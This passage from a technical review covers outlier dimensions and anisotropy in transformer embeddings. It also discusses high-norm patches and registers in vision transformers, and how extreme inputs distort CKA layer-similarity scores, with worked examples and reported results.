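The measured average in that layer is 0.884, below 0.99, so coordinate 667 must vary. Suppose it is 220 for four fifths of tokens and 20 for the rest, which keeps the mean at 180, and suppose the other coordinates are unrelated. Two tokens with high values then have a similarity of 0.99, a high and a low one 0.68, and two low ones 0.47. The average is 0.87, close to the measured figure. In this example, a single coordinate determines which pairs look similar, and two tokens that share its low value look the least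 alike.

A large mean and a large variance therefore do different damage, and the last two columns of the table separate them reasonably well. The top coordinate in GPT-2's layer 11 supplies over a quarter of the average similarity, but removing it hardly changes which pairs look similar, so it acts almost like a constant. In layer 11 of BERT, the other 767 coordinates explain only 4.6 percent of the variance in similarity. Removing the top three coordinates leaves 35 percent in GPT-2's layer 11 and 23 percent in its layer 12. (The paper prints identical figures for removing three and removing five coordinates in every transformer layer, so one of the two sets is probably a mistake.)

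### What each correction repairs

**Centering** subtracts each coordinate's mean over tokens. This removes a large mean but not a large variance, so a coordinate with a large variance still dominates the cosine similarity. In the example with two values, 220 becomes 40 and 20 becomes −160. The average similarity falls from 0.87 to 0.26, but two tokens still have a similarity of 0.78 if both values are 40, 0.98 if both are −160, and −0.87 if they differ.

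**Standardization** also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which is 80 for coordinate 667 in the example. The values of coordinate 667 become 0.5 and −2, about the same size as those of the other standardized coordinates.

**Whitening** goes further and removes correlations between coordinates. With $\mu$ as the mean vector and $\Sigma$ as the table of variances and covariances, one common version computes

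$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu).$$

This matters when the dominant direction runs across many coordinates instead of lying along one. In the first worked example of this report, the hundred activations with a single common cause had equal variances, so standardization would leave 80.2 percent of the variance in one direction. Whitening would give that direction the same variance as the others, but it also amplifies directions in which the data hardly vary, and these may contain mostly noise.

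**Rank correlation** replaces each vector's values with their ranks from 1 to 768 and correlates the ranks, so it needs no statistics from other tokens. A coordinate that always ranks highest adds only 0.004 to the correlation, whether its value is 18 or 180. However, if many ordinary coordinates have different means, their order will be similar in every vector, and every pair of vectors will still look somewhat alike.

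Timkey and van Schijndel compared all of these methods except whitening on 4,577 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences and checked how closely the model's ranking of the pairs matched the human ranking. Standardization worked best, improving the match in every layer of every model except BERT's early layers. Rank correlation helped in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardization. Centering helped in most layers but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary most.

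Subtracting the mean and removing the top seven principal components generally helped, but cosine similarities in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still matched the ratings poorly. Removing only one component worked better in RoBERTa, which shows how much the results depend on the number of components the researcher chooses to remove.

Earlier work found that the last layers of these models match human ratings poorly, and some researchers concluded that those layers specialize in predicting words at the expense of meaning. After standardization, the later layers matched the ratings as well as the middle ones or better, so they already contained the information about meaning.

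Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) tested whitening in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*. They estimated the mean and covariances from up to 100,000 samples per model, then compared cosine similarities with human ratings of word pairs (WordSim-353 and SimLex-999) and sentence pairs (STS-B). The table gives the rank correlations before and after whitening. SimCSE-BERT is a version of BERT trained to spread its sentence vectors apart.

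| Model | Average cosine before | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.097 → 0.411 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.266 → 0.457 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.412 → 0.465 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.536 → 0.545 | 0.840 → 0.786 |
| Word2Vec | 0.059 | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.441 → 0.469 | 0.707 → 0.684 |

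Whitening reduced the average cosine to between 0.001 and 0.013 in all five models. It greatly improved GPT-2's similarities, improved word similarities in RoBERTa and BERT, and slightly worsened similarities between vectors that were already well spread. Because whitening brings the average cosine close to zero almost by construction, a value near zero doesn't prove that similarities have become more meaningful.

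### When cosine similarity is safe

In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) looked for a way to predict whether a model's vectors need such treatment. The study compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders, from small sentence models to 7-billion-parameter language models. It scored each measure by its rank correlation with the labels in seven sets of sentence pairs.

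The share of total variance in the single most variable coordinate best predicted how much other measures improved on cosine similarity. Parupudi called an encoder crowded if this share exceeded 1 percent. The best alternative beat cosine similarity by an average of 0.001 on the ten well-spread encoders and by 0.055 on the nine crowded ones, where cosine similarity scored only 0.324. Rank correlation alone gained 0.053 on the crowded encoders. Across all 19 encoders, this share correlated with the gain from the best alternative at 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case with 41 percent of its variance in one coordinate.

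Correlating two vectors across their coordinates did not help, because it ranked pairs almost exactly as cosine similarity did.

To test whether the dominant directions cause the problem, Parupudi removed the top ten principal components. On crowded encoders, cosine similarity's score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over it shrank by 87 percent. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10 percent. On well-spread encoders, removing the top ten components lowered the score by 0.014, because the leading directions carry useful information. This is good evidence against applying the correction to every model.

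Most of the well-spread encoders had been trained to make cosine similarity reflect meaning. Multilingual BERT is an exception, since it is well spread without such training. E5-Mistral had the training, but its vectors are still crowded.

The problem persists in newer language models. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports anisotropy from 0.491 in Mistral 7B to 0.997 in Gemma 3 1B. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the most variable coordinate holds about 9 percent of the variance on average, with a range of 1 to 17 percent across models. That is far less than in GPT-2, but it would still put most of these models in Parupudi's crowded group.

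### Tests for social bias

Ono and colleagues whitened their vectors in order to recheck a widely used test of bias, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It asks, for example, whether the names of flowers are closer to pleasant words than the names of insects are. For a word $w$ and two sets of attribute words $A$ and $B$, let $s(w)$ be the average cosine similarity of $w$ to $A$ minus its average similarity to $B$. The effect size for two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, is

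$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}.$$

In ten such tests on each of seven models, whitening changed the statistical significance of 22 of the 70 results. Twelve associations lost significance and 10 gained it. In GPT-2, weapons were closer to pleasant words than musical instruments were before whitening, with an effect size of −0.87. After whitening, the effect size was 1.05, in the expected direction.

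A model's anisotropy did not reliably predict how many of its results would change. RoBERTa had an average cosine of 0.954 and one changed result, while BERT had an average cosine of 0.821 and five. The formula suggests that this is because the effects of a constant coordinate can cancel. If the coordinate raises every similarity equally, the increase cancels when $s(w)$ takes a difference. If it also shrinks all differences by the same factor, that factor cancels when $d$ divides by the standard deviation. For vectors of equal length, a constant offset therefore produces a high average cosine but leaves the effect size unchanged, and only coordinates that vary between the words can change the result.

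Ono and colleagues treat the return of the expected association between weapons and unpleasant words as a sign that whitening makes the test more valid. But eight of the 12 associations that disappeared came from the three tests on race, which also match well-established findings in people. By the same reasoning, losing them would count against whitening. The study shows convincingly that the test depends on how researchers treat the dominant directions, but it is weaker evidence that the whitened results are correct.

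### Do models need these coordinates?

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT Busters* that BERT depends on its outlier dimensions. Two coordinates, 308 and 381, have extreme LayerNorm gains and shifts in many layers. Setting these gains and shifts to zero, 48 parameters out of 110 million, raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. Removing outlier dimensions also raised RoBERTa's loss from 1.99 to 7.85 and XLNet's from 5.2 to 8.4. In a large GPT-2, removing one coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but removing six raised perplexity more than 300-fold.

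Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one coordinate at a time in a single late layer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had almost no influence on the predictions. This seems to contradict the damage Kovaleva and colleagues found when they removed such coordinates from every layer, but the difference probably comes from which layers were changed. Removing the coordinates only from BERT's last layer caused little disruption, and the damage grew as Kovaleva and colleagues included earlier layers. Later layers evidently use these coordinates, so removing them has little effect at the end of the network, where few or no layers follow.

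BERT could also learn to work without the two coordinates. Removing both after training for a specific task lowered accuracy on a test of logical inference by 27.9 points, but removing them before that training lowered it by only 1.4 points.

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that the size of the activations in these same outlier dimensions of BERT and RoBERTa correlated with the token's frequency in the training text. The correlation was much stronger than in random coordinates. For coordinate 381, it peaked in layers 4 to 6, where removing the coordinate also did the most harm. In an example from BERT, removing the outliers erased the vertical stripes in the attention maps.

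Word frequency can therefore be a common cause of similarity. Two words that are about equally common get similar values in a coordinate that dominates the cosine, so they look related whatever they mean. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions also respond strongly to periods and to the first position in the text.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found that these coordinates serve to favor frequent tokens in the last layer of larger models. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median magnitude over 50,000 Wikipedia passages was in the top 1 percent of all values in the layer. The eight models they tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each had between 4 and 38 outliers. Setting these to zero lowered the accuracy of next-token prediction from 49.2 to 41.8 percent in Llama 3 8B and from 49.9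 to 32.2 percent in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Setting the same number of randomly chosen coordinates to zero changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

With every dimension except the outliers set to zero, Pythia-12B predicted just 195 different tokens, compared with 7,504 normally, and chose "the" for 15,272 of the passages. The output matrix has large entries for frequent tokens in the outlier dimensions, so these dimensions add a nearly constant amount to those tokens' logits. They add about 5 to the logit of "the" even where the model correctly predicts "States", and the other dimensions have to outweigh this. The outlier dimensions thus make common words likely by default, and the model then corrects this from context.

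Five of the eight models showed this pattern. In OPT and Gemma, removing the outlier dimensions hardly changed accuracy, so a model can have them without using them this way. The results also conflict with those of Puccetti and colleagues, who found that removing BERT's outliers made it predict frequent words more often. BERT fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, and Puccetti and colleagues disabled coordinates in all layers, so the two groups may have studied different mechanisms.

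The coordinates are still not a good basis for comparing words. A constant that favors "the" improves predictions but adds the same amount to every comparison of two vectors, so it makes sense to remove it before measuring similarity and leave it in the network. Standardizing the variable part needs more thought, because it would remove much of the information a researcher needs to tell whether a model separates common words from rare ones.

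### Does attention itself produce anisotropy?

One common explanation for anisotropy in general is word frequency, because the training loss keeps pushing the vectors of rare words in one shared direction. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) develops a related explanation, in which training strengthens a few directions that are already prominent in the text. The paper also summarizes arguments that anisotropy may help models by reducing the number of directions they effectively use.

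Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) argue in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that word frequency alone cannot explain high average cosines. They found high averages in character-level and byte-level models, which have no rare words in their vocabulary, and in transformers for speech and, with some exceptions, for images. Most of the convolutional image networks they tested had low average cosines.

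Godey and colleagues propose that attention itself favors a shared direction. A head can focus sharply on a few tokens only if its attention scores are large, which can happen when its queries and keys all drift along one line. In an untrained transformer block, adding the same vector to every input made the attention weights more concentrated. Across training checkpoints of BERT models, the average query and average key of almost every head came to point in the same or opposite directions, while attention became sharper. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and that they have not shown that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

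*Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) reports a counterexample, the large Pythia models, whose vectors are isotropic. Macocco and colleagues nevertheless counted 36 outlier dimensions in the last layer of Pythia-12B, so whether a model appears isotropic may depend on the layer and the measure.

Anisotropy can also arise without attention. Mamba has no attention, but *Lost in State Space* (2026) found that its final states for ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Averaging the model's token outputs for each sentence instead gave a similarity of 0.453.

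## High-norm patches in vision transformers

Vision transformers also produce a few tokens with extreme values. Each token corresponds to a patch of the image, so these extreme tokens appear as bright spots on the maps researchers use to see what a model has recognized.

A vision transformer cuts an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into square patches with sides of $P$ pixels, which gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

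patches. With 14-pixel patches, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 16-by-16 grid of 256 patches. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, and the model adds information about the patch's position. The patches then go through attention and feed-forward layers as words do, except that every token can attend to every other. Most models also have a class token, which belongs to no patch and whose final vector represents the whole image.

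Each patch keeps its place in the grid, so researchers can display the patches' values as an image. A feature map shows the patches' final vectors, or only their lengths (norms). Other programs use these vectors to outline objects or estimate depth. An attention map shows how much attention the class token gives each patch in the last layer, usually averaged over heads. People read it as a map of the regions the model relied on. This reading assumes that the vector for the whole image is a weighted average of what its patches show. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) calls this the patch integration assumption.

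### Background patches that describe the whole image

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that LOST, a method that finds objects in photographs without any labels, worked well with Meta's image model DINO but poorly with its stronger successor, DINOv2. DINOv2's attention maps had isolated bright spots on plain background, and the final vectors of those patches were about ten times as long as the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors had norms (lengths) below 100. Darcet and colleagues set a cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37 percent of patches, or about 6 in a grid of 256, exceeded it. If the vectors of those patches are ten times as long as the rest, they account for 71 percent of the total squared length.

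*Vision Transformers Need Registers* reports high-norm patches in DINOv2, in OpenCLIP (trained to match images with captions) and in DeiT-III (trained on labeled images), but not in DINO. Only the three largest of the six DINOv2 models had them. They appeared about a third of the way through training, at around layer 15 of 40, and mostly in patches that looked nearly the same as their neighbors.

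To find out what these patches contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on the vectors of single patches.

| Test | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the grid (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet category (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |

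A classifier can therefore identify an aircraft far better from a high-norm patch of empty sky than from an ordinary patch, although the advantage is small on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse them to store information about the whole image. Two such patches in opposite corners may look related because both contain information about the same image, even if the corners show different things.

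LOST locates an object by linking patches whose vectors have a positive similarity, starting from the patch with the fewest links, adding patches that resemble it and drawing a box around the result. This works if objects resemble the rest of the image less than the background does. LOST is therefore vulnerable to background patches with unusual vectors, which can probably pass for an object when it chooses the starting patch. On the VOC 2007 photographs, LOST placed the box correctly in 35.3 percent of images with DINOv2, compared with 61.9 percent with DINO.

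### Retraining with registers

Darcet and colleagues added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input and trained the models from scratch, so that the models could store this information in the registers instead of in image patches. Registers take part in attention like any other token, but they don't correspond to any part of the image, and the model discards them at the end.

The high norms moved to the registers, leaving no outliers among the patches, and the information moved with them. In a DINOv2 model without registers, a classifier given a single high-norm patch identified the type of aircraft in 73.3 percent of cases. In a model with one register, a classifier given the register did so in 71.1 percent. Accuracy from an ordinary patch was about 15 percent in both models. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but Darcet and colleagues generally used four, which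 adds less than 2 percent to the computation.

| Model | Objects found by LOST, VOC 2007 | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score, ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 35.3 → 55.4 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 |
| DeiT-III | 11.7 → 27.1 | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 → 37.1 | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 |

Registers greatly improved object discovery in two of the models and slightly worsened it in OpenCLIP. For OpenCLIP, LOST used the value vectors from an attention layer, and the matrix that computes them already filters out most of the outliers, so few were left to distort the results.

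These experiments compare separately trained models, which differ in all their weights. They show that a model will use registers if it has them, but they don't show how the original model produces high-norm patches.

### Moving the values without retraining

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the patches to their source in models that were already trained. In a base-size OpenCLIP model, the largest patch norm jumps in the feed-forward part of layer 6, and the class token's attention concentrates on a few patches right afterwards. Fewer than 10 neurons in that layer were consistently very active at the patches that became extreme. Jiang and colleagues call such neurons register neurons and find and use them as follows:

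1. Run the model on a set of images and mark every patch whose norm exceeds a threshold, 75 for OpenCLIP and 150 for DINOv2.
2. For each feed-forward neuron up to about the layer where the high norms appear, average its activation over the marked patches.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages, 10 in OpenCLIP and 45 in the large DINOv2 model.
4. Add one extra token to the input, with all its values set to zero.
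5. While the model runs, copy each register neuron's highest activation to the extra token and set that neuron to zero at every other token.

The extra token, a test-time register, then takes on the high norm and the attention, and the image patches no longer have outliers. Jiang and colleagues could send the high norms to any patches they chose, and arranged them in the shape of a heart. Editing the same number of random neurons in each layer did not move the high norms, even when those neurons were given the register neurons' high activations.

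LOST's score on VOC 2007 rose from 32.2 to 53.8 percent with DINOv2, close to the 56.2 percent of a model trained with registers. It barely changed with OpenCLIP, from 30.8 to 30.9 percent. OpenCLIP's attention maps did become more useful for separating objects from background. Their overlap with the true outlines rose from 34.7 to 40.0 percent, although the share of correctly labeled pixels fell from 76.0 to 74.2 percent.

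Some token has to hold these values for the models to perform well. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero without copying their activations to an extra token, OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 20 percent. When they copied the activations to an extra token, accuracy stayed at 71.3 percent.

They also used the neurons to test whether a high-norm patch loses its local content. The image model CLIP often misclassifies an object when someone has written another object's name on it. Moving the high norms onto the patches with writing cut the success rate of this attack from 50.5 to 7.5 percent, about as much as blanking out the writing in the image (7.6 percent). The earlier tests with linear models showed only that local content is hard to read from high-norm patches, while this experiment shows that making a patch high-norm largely stops its content from affecting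 the answer.

### Why filtering the map is weaker evidence

A simpler way to clean the map is to delete the bright spots or replace them with the average of their neighbors. That would work equally well if the spots came from a few neurons, an attention layer or a fault in the plotting software, so its success isn't evidence about the cause. It also leaves the model's computation unchanged, including any information already passed from those patches to the class token. Editing the register neurons tests the prediction that moving their activations to another position will move the high norms there too, without changing any weights.

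In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) masked the strongest attention sink in a large CLIP model, which normally has two or three extreme patches per image. Another patch then grew to an extreme norm and drew the attention instead, and masking that one produced the next. Measuring the importance of high-norm patches by masking them would underestimate it, because the model replaces them.

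In *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to produce the patch vectors of SigLIP 2, an image encoder that also has high-norm patches. Leaving those patches out of the training loss raised the error score for the generated images from 5.89 to 6.06. Adding test-time registers to the encoder lowered it to 4.63. The main problem is apparently the local content those patches have lost rather than their large values, since ignoring the patches doesn't restore that content.

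Jiang and colleagues identify the neurons that produce the high values, but they don't explain why those neurons respond to plain background. They mostly study two models, and they acknowledge that attention layers or position signals may also contribute.

### What a register contains

Registers can differ between images even when their cosine similarity is close to 1. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, Lappe and Giese found that the longest register vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images. Earlier researchers had concluded from similarly high figures that high-norm patches do not depend on the image, but a few enormous coordinates dominate this similarity, as a single coordinate does in XLNet. LayerNorm shrinks these large coordinates before the attention layer, which can then use the smaller coordinates that vary between images.

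Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, tested whether models need the information in their registers by replacing the registers of small and base-size models after every layer. In the small version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, setting the registers to zero cut ImageNet accuracy from 62.0 to 25.4 percent. Replacing them with their averages, with matching random noise or with registers from other images left accuracy at 62.0 or 62.1 percent. These models therefore need plausible register values, but the values don't have to come from the image being processed. Likewise, setting the massive activations in Llama 2 to zero does great damage, while replacing them with their averages does almost none.

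Larger models may depend more on what the registers contain. Lappe and Giese found that the class token attends mostly to patches in small models but more to registers in the two largest. In those two, the class token's attention map over the patches looks clean but covers only a small part of what the token takes in. For one image, the attention output computed from the patches alone had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full output, so the map showed almost nothing about how the model arrived at its final vector. Researchers should report the share of attention that goes to registers along with the map.

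### Other architectures

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., March 2026) repeated the original experiments on more models. It confirmed the findings for the largest DINOv2 model but found that in other models, size is a poor predictor of high-norm patches. Small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III have them, and the base-size OpenCLIP is affected at least as much as a much larger version. DINO and the small and base versions of DINOv2 have none. In the large DINOv2 model, some patches with ordinary norms receive a great deal of attention, so a bright spot on an attention map doesn't always mark a high-norm patch.

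They also tested Swin and PVT, which process images at several resolutions. For each model, they compared the highest-norm 2 percent of patches with the rest.

| Model | Position: ordinary | Position: high-norm | ImageNet: ordinary | ImageNet: high-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 45.5% | 7.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2, small | 28.1% | 19.2% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 6.8% | 8.2% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
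| DeiT-III, medium | 7.5% | 7.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| Swin, small | 19.4% | 13.4% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT, b2 | 37.8% | 100% | 69.3% | 63.5% |

High-norm patches carry more information about the whole image in the giant DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, only slightly more in Swin, and less in PVT. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute PVT's perfect position score to its convolutions, which preserve spatial information. A simpler explanation may be that PVT's final grid has only 49 patches, so the top 2 percent is about one patch per image. If that patch is usually in the same position, a classifier can learn the position without using any information in the vector.

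Selecting the 2 percent of patches with the highest norms returns patches even in models that have no outliers, such as the small DINOv2. This weakens a recent challenge to the idea that high-norm patches store global information. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the 2.37 percent of patches with the highest norms in that model and found mostly background texture, but those may be ordinary patches rather than outliers.

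Baxevanakis and colleagues could test registers only in DINOv2, the one model in their study with public versions that include them. With registers, ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.50 points in the small version, 0.38 in the base, 0.68 in the large and 0.39 in the giant. The small and base versions had no high-norm patches, so gains of this size probably have another cause, such as differences between training runs.

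Registers also don't remove a broader bias toward the background. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured how often the patch most similar to the class token lies within the box around the labeled object. The rate was 42.7 percent for a standard vision transformer, 41.5 percent for one with registers, and 68.4 percent for a convolutional network. They argue that models trained only on whole-image labels learn to use plentiful background patches as a shortcut, and that high norms are a late symptom. When they built the class token from only the most stable patch values, the rate rose to 55.1 percent and the high norms disappeared. This is compatible with the register neurons, which could be how a trained model carries out the shortcut.

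*DINOv3* (2025) compares several remedies in a model with 7 billion parameters. Four registers removed the high-norm patches most cleanly, but ImageNet accuracy rose only from 86.4 to 86.6 percent, and the segmentation score fell from 53.2 to 53.0. Registers did not remove the model's outlier dimensions, which grew from layer to layer. The final LayerNorm scales them down, so the developers recommend applying it before using the last layer's vectors. For earlier layers, where that LayerNorm sometimes made results worse, they standardize each coordinate instead.

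## Similarity scores between networks and layers

Researchers also compare whole layers to find out whether two networks have learned the same thing or whether one network has more layers than it needs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2019, compares how each layer arranges the same inputs. If one network puts two images close together and a third far away, a similar network should do so too. CKA doesn't match layers coordinate by coordinate, because they may differ in size and coordinate 5 in one network has no particular relation to coordinate 5 in another.

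### Calculating linear CKA

Let $X$ be the table of activations in one layer, with a row for each of $n$ inputs and a column for each coordinate, and let $Y$ be the same table for the other layer. Linear CKA, the usual version, takes three steps:

1. Subtract each column's mean from its values.
2. Take the dot product of every pair of rows in $X$, which gives a table $K$ with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Do the same with $Y$ to get a table $L$.
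3. Treat $K$ and $L$ as two long lists of numbers and compute their cosine similarity.

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Apart from a constant factor, $X^\top Y$ contains the covariance of every coordinate in one layer with every coordinate in the other, so CKA adds up squared covariances. If each layer has only one coordinate, CKA is the square of the Pearson correlation between the two coordinates. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating all of a layer's vectors or multiplying them by the same number doesn't change it.

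### One extreme input

Suppose two networks with two coordinates each process five inputs.

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 5 | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |

On the first four inputs alone, the networks are unrelated and CKA is 0. Adding the fifth gives the second coordinate a mean of 2, so its centered values are −2 four times and 8 once, and their squares sum to 80. The squares in the first coordinate sum to 4. The only covariance between the networks comes from the second coordinate, and

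$$\text{CKA} = \frac{80^2}{4^2 + 80^2} = \frac{6400}{6416} = 0.998.$$

The diagonal of $K$ contains squared lengths, and step 3 squares them again, so an input whose vector is ten times as long as another's counts about ten thousand times as much. The large values don't need to be in matching coordinates, because CKA ignores rotation. The first token in a language model is such an input, and Cárdenas Piepereit left it out before computing CKA.

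An extreme input can also hide a similarity. If network B had the same values as network A on the first four inputs but (0, 0) on the fifth, CKA would be only 0.05. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, compared 10,000 vectors from a vision transformer with a copy in which they had moved 2 percent of the vectors in random directions. As they moved these vectors farther, CKA fell almost to zero, although the other 98 percent were identical. Davari et al. (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, formally explain this sensitivity and show that researchers can often change a CKA score considerably while hardly changing what the network does.

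Soares and colleagues propose measuring similarity as the share of input triplets for which two networks agree on whether input A is closer to B or to C. Unrelated networks score about 0.5, whatever their size. An outlier affects only the triplets that include it, so moving the representations of 2 percent of the inputs can change at most about 6 percent of the comparisons.

### Blocks of layers that look alike

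A map of CKA scores for every pair of layers in a large image network often contains a large bright square, which marks a long run of layers that all look nearly identical. One suggested interpretation was that many of these layers are redundant.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the squares to a small group of images. They trained ResNets, convolutional networks with residual connections, on two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and on images of tissue samples (Patch Camelyon). The squares appeared in networks that were very deep or very wide for the amount of training data.

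Their analysis starts from another way of writing CKA. Let $\lambda_X^i$ be the variance along principal component $i$ of $X$, and let $u_X^i$ be the list of the inputs' positions along that component, scaled to length 1. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\,(u_X^i\cdot u_Y^j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}.$$

If the first component holds nearly all the variance in both layers, CKA is close to $(u_X^1\cdot u_Y^1)^2$, which measures how similarly the two layers arrange the inputs along their first components. Layers inside the blocks had such a component. Most images had small values along it, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These were the same images throughout a block, and their activation vectors were very long and pointed in similar directions.

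The dominant images shared a background color, which was blue in one training run of a 164-layer ResNet and white in another run that differed only in its random seed. Nguyen and colleagues then made plain images by filling the frame with the color of a photograph's top left pixel. In the first network, solid blue images produced even larger activations than the photographs did. In the second, solid blue produced much smaller activations, and solid white produced the large ones. Background color alone was therefore enough to produce the large activations.

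To test whether these images caused the blocks, Nguyen and colleagues left them out of the comparison without retraining the networks. Dropping the 10 percent of test images with the largest values removed the blocks in all three runs of the 164-layer network that they examined. In one run, dropping 1 percent was enough. In a batch of 128 images, they counted only 2 dominant images for the 164-layer network but 14 for a shallower network with ten times the usual width.

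The layers of a ResNet pass information directly to one another, so a high similarity score inside a block partly reflects a real connection. But the score shows only that the layers preserve the contrast between a few images and the rest. It doesn't show whether the layers treat ordinary photographs alike, and the blocks are poor evidence that the layers could be deleted.

The dominant images also explain why the blocks looked so different between seeds. If blue images are extreme in one network and white ones in the other, each network has outliers that the other lacks, which lowers CKA. Nguyen and colleagues trained more networks with a penalty on any first component that held more than 20 percent of a layer's variance. The blocks disappeared, and networks with different seeds became more similar. Accuracy didn't fall, and for a 218-layer network on CIFAR-100 it rose from 74.1 to 75.1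 percent.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

CKA can be high without any extreme inputs, because both networks receive the same images. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, trained or not. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) treats this similarity between inputs as a common cause of the tables $K$ and $L$, and removes it by regression.

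They first compute a table $K^0$ of dot products between the inputs' pixels. For each network they then fit a straight line that predicts the entries of its table from those of $K^0$, and keep the residuals:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(K^0_{ij})^2}, \qquad K' = K - \hat\alpha K^0.$$

This is the same adjustment as a partial correlation, except that each observation is a pair of inputs. CKA requires tables without negative eigenvalues, but the residuals usually have some. Cui and colleagues set the negative eigenvalues to zero before computing the adjusted score.

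They illustrated the method on the first layer of ResNet-18 with 20 images from CIFAR-10. They made two random networks by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every parameter of a network trained on ImageNet, using different noise for each. They also compared the original ImageNet network with a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which should have kept many of its low-level features.

| Pair of networks | CKA | Adjusted CKA |
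|---|---|---|
| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Ordinary CKA ranks the two random networks as the more similar pair, and the adjustment reverses the order. The random networks still score 0.43 after the adjustment, but the baseline is above zero because setting negative eigenvalues to zero makes any two tables look somewhat alike. For large tables of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, this step alone raises the expected score from 0 to about 0.36. The adjusted scores are useful for comparing pairs of networks, but less so for judging how similar one pair is.

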